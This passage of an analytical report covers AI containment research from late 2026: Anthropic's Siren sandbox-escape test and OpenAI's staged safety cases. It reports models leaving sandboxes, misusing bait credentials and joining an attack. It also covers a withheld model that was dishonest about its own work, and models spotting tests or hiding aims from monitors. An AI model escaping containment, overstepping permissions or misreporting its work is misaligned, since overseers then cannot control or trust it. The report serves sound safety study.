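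The incidents fit the weak claim better, though they don't prove it. Where the box was poor or absent, safety depended on the model's dispositions, which varied. One research model stopped when it saw that its target was real, and one agent at OpenAI refused to join the attack, but hundreds of others joined. The weak claim, however, covers every useful box, including the best that engineers can build, so failures of bad boxes can't establish it. To establish it, researchers would need to know how good a sandbox was before they put an agent in it and gave the agent a reason to leave, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani did later in the year.

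## September to December 2026: testing whether models stay inside, and dividing the work between safeguards

The summer's incidents showed what some agents do when a sandbox is weak or missing. But nobody had planned the ways out, so it was hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to the sandboxes and how much to the agents. On November 24, O'Rahilly and Kaviani, two researchers at Anthropic, published Siren, a test that gives a Claude model a routine job in a sandbox with a deliberate flaw and leaves something outside that would help with the job.

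### A box inside a box

Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. The researchers chose flaws that are easy to find because they wanted to test whether a model would use a way out, not how well it could find one. The tasks are ordinary system administration, and some can't be finished inside the sandbox. The bait outside is an important file, a login credential or an imitation internet service.

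The instructions steer the model toward the bait without giving it permission to leave. They might include a request to search thoroughly, emphasis on the stakes or a sense of urgency. Claude helped write and test these texts, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or that authorized an exit. A second sandbox, with no internet connection, surrounds the first. The model therefore sees a way out, which it wouldn't in a leakproof box, but can't hurt anyone by taking it.

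O'Rahilly and Kaviani count three things: whether the model looked at or tried to reach anything outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which they call "misaligned use". Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which an agent reads a credential left outside and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers see this as a model putting its task ahead of security.

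Anthropic had already found this trait in its models. In July it had blamed its summer incidents mainly on operations, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, attributes them to both poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to its products. Clubic reports that the four most recent (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes the same range from Anthropic's announcement. Misaligned use was much rarer for these four models, at 0.6 to 1.6 percent, but it was 12.7 percent for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

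The recent models went outside their sandbox without permission in about a quarter of scenarios and misused what they found outside in about one in a hundred, so how well they did depends on which of these counts as failure.

### Whether a model can leave and whether it will

Engineers usually judge a sandbox by whether a program can get out of it. In Siren the program can, so the only open question is whether it will. Kaviani told Wired, according to Infobae, that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, and that the question will become whether they resist the temptation. The two questions correspond to two factors:

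P(harmful escape) = P(model finds an exit) × P(model misuses it | model finds an exit)

Siren makes the first factor close to 1 and estimates the second. If models keep getting better at finding flaws, the first factor will rise in ordinary sandboxes too, and safety will increasingly depend on the second. The strong claim could then become true for real products.

It isn't true yet, because a well-maintained sandbox still keeps the first factor low. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 the agent notices a flaw that would give it access to something useful. That makes 100 opportunities a day. At Mythos 5's rate, the agents would exploit about 26 of them, and at a rate of 1 percent they would exploit one. Repairing half of the flaws would halve both numbers.

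Repairs may also lower the second factor. Siren's exits take little effort to use, and an agent that uses one may not be willing to spend hours looking for a hidden one. Siren doesn't measure that kind of persistence, which OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face.

### Rules, a way to report flaws and a filter

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then tried three ways to keep the models inside without repairing the sandboxes. In the first, they described the sandbox in the model's standing instructions and added six rules. The rules included that the model must not use credentials unrelated to its task or send data to unapproved destinations, and that it must stop and tell someone if it needed access it hadn't received. With these instructions, the models went outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. The recent models still went outside in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did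 in nearly a quarter.

This suggests that the recent models had gone outside mostly because nobody had told them where the boundary was, but Mythos 5 often ignored the boundary even when it knew. Since the instructions cut every model's rate by at least 68 percent, Mythos 5 must have gone outside in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more without them. All six models had the same sandboxes and rules, so the difference in their rates came from the models. This fairly directly supports the weak claim, at least for barriers that consist partly of instructions.

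Written rules also cover only what their writers thought of. Anthropic warned in an engineering post in May that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

The second measure was a tool for reporting flaws to the people who run the sandbox. It reduced how often models went outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When models could also check whether another model had already reported a flaw, recent models went outside in 1.1 to 10 percent of scenarios. The reporting tool gives a model that can't finish its job a better option than breaking out, much as Carlsmith's rewards for cooperation are meant to. It also helps engineers repair the sandbox, as long as the models report what they find.

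The third measure was a filter, a second model that checks whether each command matches the user's request before it runs. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misaligned use, the filter blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96 to 100 percent of them. But they had tuned the filter on those same episodes, so it may do worse on new ones. It also doesn't check every tool an agent can use.

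With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. But for two of the models, the completion rate on jobs they could have done from inside also fell by about nine percentage points.

If 1,700 independent trials produced no misuse, the true rate could still be almost 0.2 percent (at 95 percent confidence). But Siren's scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes. If a model always behaved the same way in a given sandbox, there would in effect be only 26 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 11 percent. The actual upper limit is somewhere between these two figures. Anthropic says these measures only make an exit less likely, so operators must still configure and patch their sandboxes.

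### Limits of the Siren results

Anthropic says the rates don't estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. The scenarios are designed to tempt the models, so ordinary work should produce fewer cases. But some real conditions could be worse than the tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had several days and hundreds of other agents to encourage them.

The researchers also can't fully explain why the newer models did better. Anthropic partly credits training that discourages models from crossing limits, but says this isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2, whose use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. Nobody is sure why. If developers don't know what caused an improvement, they can't count on the next model to keep it. Anthropic now publishes Siren results in the technical documents for its new models, starting with Haiku 5.5, and uses them in release decisions. This makes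 it important to keep the test separate from training, because a model that has practiced on similar scenarios may learn to recognize the bait without respecting boundaries more generally.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the results even harder to interpret. The four recent models, which behaved best, mentioned a possible test in their reasoning in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older ones. O'Rahilly and Kaviani can't tell whether this awareness made the models more cautious or training produced both traits.

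A rough calculation suggests that voiced suspicion doesn't account for the whole improvement. The worst figures for any recent model are misaligned use in 1.6 percent of scenarios and voiced suspicion in 67 percent. If all the misuse happened in the other 33 percent, the rate there would be about 4.8 percent, still well below the 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the model may have had suspicions it didn't voice. The scenarios that made it suspicious may also have been the most tempting, which would mean the others were easier to pass.

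Suspecting a test might even make a model behave worse. In *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly says other experiments at Anthropic unexpectedly showed that Claude may respect limits better when it believes the situation is real. The source is a Russian news article that elsewhere confuses misaligned use with attempted escape. O'Rahilly's claim would fit the summer's events, in which Mythos 5 continued an attack after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A test that a model recognizes as a test could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

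### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Siren tests models after most of their training is complete, but the summer's incidents showed that a model can do harm before then. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

OpenAI had begun to respond to this in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also paused many other projects until it could move them to more secure systems, and prioritized safety and alignment work in the move. This is an example of the reverse claim, since some of OpenAI's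 alignment research had to wait for better containment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make one as rigorous for AI.

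The Indian Express describes alignment training, containment and monitoring as three pillars. The alignment proposals aim mainly to stop training from rewarding bad habits. AI agents and people would check the training tasks for flaws, and the programs that grade a model's work would penalize it for exploiting any that remained. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide what it intends. Developers would track how often a model recognizes that it is in a test and set thresholds that would block the model from going further.

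OpenAI proposes having versions of the model that are still in training attack the sandbox, so that engineers can fix the gaps these versions find. This tests the sandbox against the abilities it has to withstand. But it works only if the attacking model does its best and reports what it finds, and a misaligned model might hide a flaw. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Barrett and Baum called this AI enforcement, and it makes containment depend on whether the defending models are aligned.

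The third pillar includes storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, a feature Babcock and colleagues wanted in a container in 2016.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi outlines the procedures that go with these safeguards, including written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model. He calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it.

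He is right about attempts, because a good sandbox prevents harm whatever the model is trying to do. If developers recorded only harm, every model in a good sandbox would look aligned, and developers would learn less about the models from the records as the sandbox improved.

### One model in three stages

The September proposals cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, extends the approach from training to public release. It describes three stages, with a safety review before a model can move to the next. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, so it uses several layers of protection at every stage. The relative importance of these layers changes as the model moves through the stages.

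Suppose OpenAI is developing a new coding model. In the research stage, the model practices programming tasks in a sandbox, which runs in a virtual machine on a cluster with no live internet access. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at this stage, so it depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. It can also stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

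In the second stage, OpenAI's employees use the model in their own work. It can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Containment is less useful here because the model needs this access to do its job. If it tried to send confidential code to an outside service, it might already have most of the access it needed. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, controls in the surrounding software and live monitoring.

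In the third stage, customers use the model, some of them on their own computers. Each customer chooses which files and accounts to connect, so OpenAI no longer decides what the model can access. Careful customers may run the model in a sandbox, but OpenAI can't assume that they will. Safety therefore depends much more on the model's alignment and the controls built into the product than it did during training.

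An example with invented numbers illustrates how much alignment has to improve before release. Suppose the model attempts something harmful in 20 out of every 1,000 tasks, and the research sandbox stops 99 percent of these attempts, so that 0.2 tasks per 1,000 result in harm. If the safeguards around the released model stop only half of all attempts, the model has to make 50 times fewer attempts, or 0.4 per 1,000 tasks, to be equally safe. To show by testing alone that the rate is that low, developers would need about 7,500 independent trials without an attempt, more than four times the number of scenarios in Siren. Each attempt may also do more harm once the model can reach customers' data.

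At least one model has failed to reach the last stage. In late September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done, and that it was also worse about going ahead without permission or using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Such unauthorized actions would do little damage in a sandbox with no internet access but could do a lot on a customer's computer, so they were a good reason not to release the model.

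OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it. That is sensible, but developers who keep retraining a model until it passes should keep some tests out of the retraining, because otherwise the model may learn only to pass the tests.

### The circle

Developers keep a model in a sandbox because they don't know whether it is aligned, and they relax that containment when tests run inside the sandbox suggest that it is.

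This is reasonable in principle. Pilots learn in simulators before they fly passengers, and the training works because a simulator is a lot like an airplane and trainees aren't pretending to be good pilots. A sandbox is less like the outside world, because it is meant to remove the opportunities that matter most. A model might also behave well only until it gets out, which is the treacherous turn Bostrom described. Passing the sandbox test is therefore weakest as evidence about the situations that the next stage adds.

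Passing a test means little if most misaligned models pass too, so developers need to check that their tests catch models known to be misaligned. OpenAI's guidelines include backtesting, which could mean running a new test on the research model that attacked Hugging Face. But developers can only do this with misaligned models they have already identified, and those may be the easiest to catch.

It would also help to know how models behave when they don't suspect a test. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. It recommended studying both evaluation awareness and reasoning in which a model disguises its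 aims. Records of real work could supplement the tests, because a model has less reason to think an employee's ordinary request is staged. But developers get most of these records only after relaxing containment.

Outside investigators can look for causes that a pass rate doesn't show. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Its scope is much broader than that of the six-day investigation at OpenAI, which had to leave out how the agents' behavior arose. If METR can trace a bad behavior to a particular kind of training, developers can look for the same cause in other models, including those that pass every test.

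Finally, developers can widen a model's access in small, reversible steps. Suppose they give a model one new permission and see 300 uses without a problem. At 95 percent confidence, the rate of misuse is below about 1 percent, provided the model keeps behaving as it did in those 300 uses. A model that is waiting for a better opportunity would break that condition. But small steps limit what it can gain at each stage, and if it acts too early, the developers can revoke the permission. Small steps also make each mistake less harmful, so the evidence for each step doesn't have to be as strong, though they don't remove the circularity.

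### Noticing when containment has failed

Taking a permission back depends on someone noticing the misuse. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, argues that the laboratories moved quickly to tighten restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. She adds that people need to see what a system is doing to contain or control it.

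The companies' records partly support her. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until days after Hugging Face had announced it, and Anthropic didn't learn of a January incident until August. In both cases, the developers kept working as if containment were intact after it had failed.

OpenAI has since become faster at detecting such incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system, when tested on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The replay has the same weakness as the test of Anthropic's filter, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and an alert reached a person within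 minutes. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Even good detection times leave part of Verma's criticism unanswered, because they cover only detected incidents. If a developer notices seven of ten incidents within 15 minutes but never learns of the other three, its records will contain only fast detections. The three it missed are also likely to involve the models that are best at hiding, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

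Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities in a November 30 post. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve, and the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

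Altman and Brockman warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. That is a reason to limit how far AI capabilities exceed ours, as well as to work on containment and the system's goals. The limits would have to apply to OpenAI's competitors too, because pausing alone is expensive, as the company says it learned in September. Vinge made a similar point about competition in 1993.

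Such a threshold would also need a way to measure how reliable monitoring is. Developers can stage misbehavior and count how much of it their monitors catch, but a model more capable than its developers may misbehave in ways they didn't think to stage.
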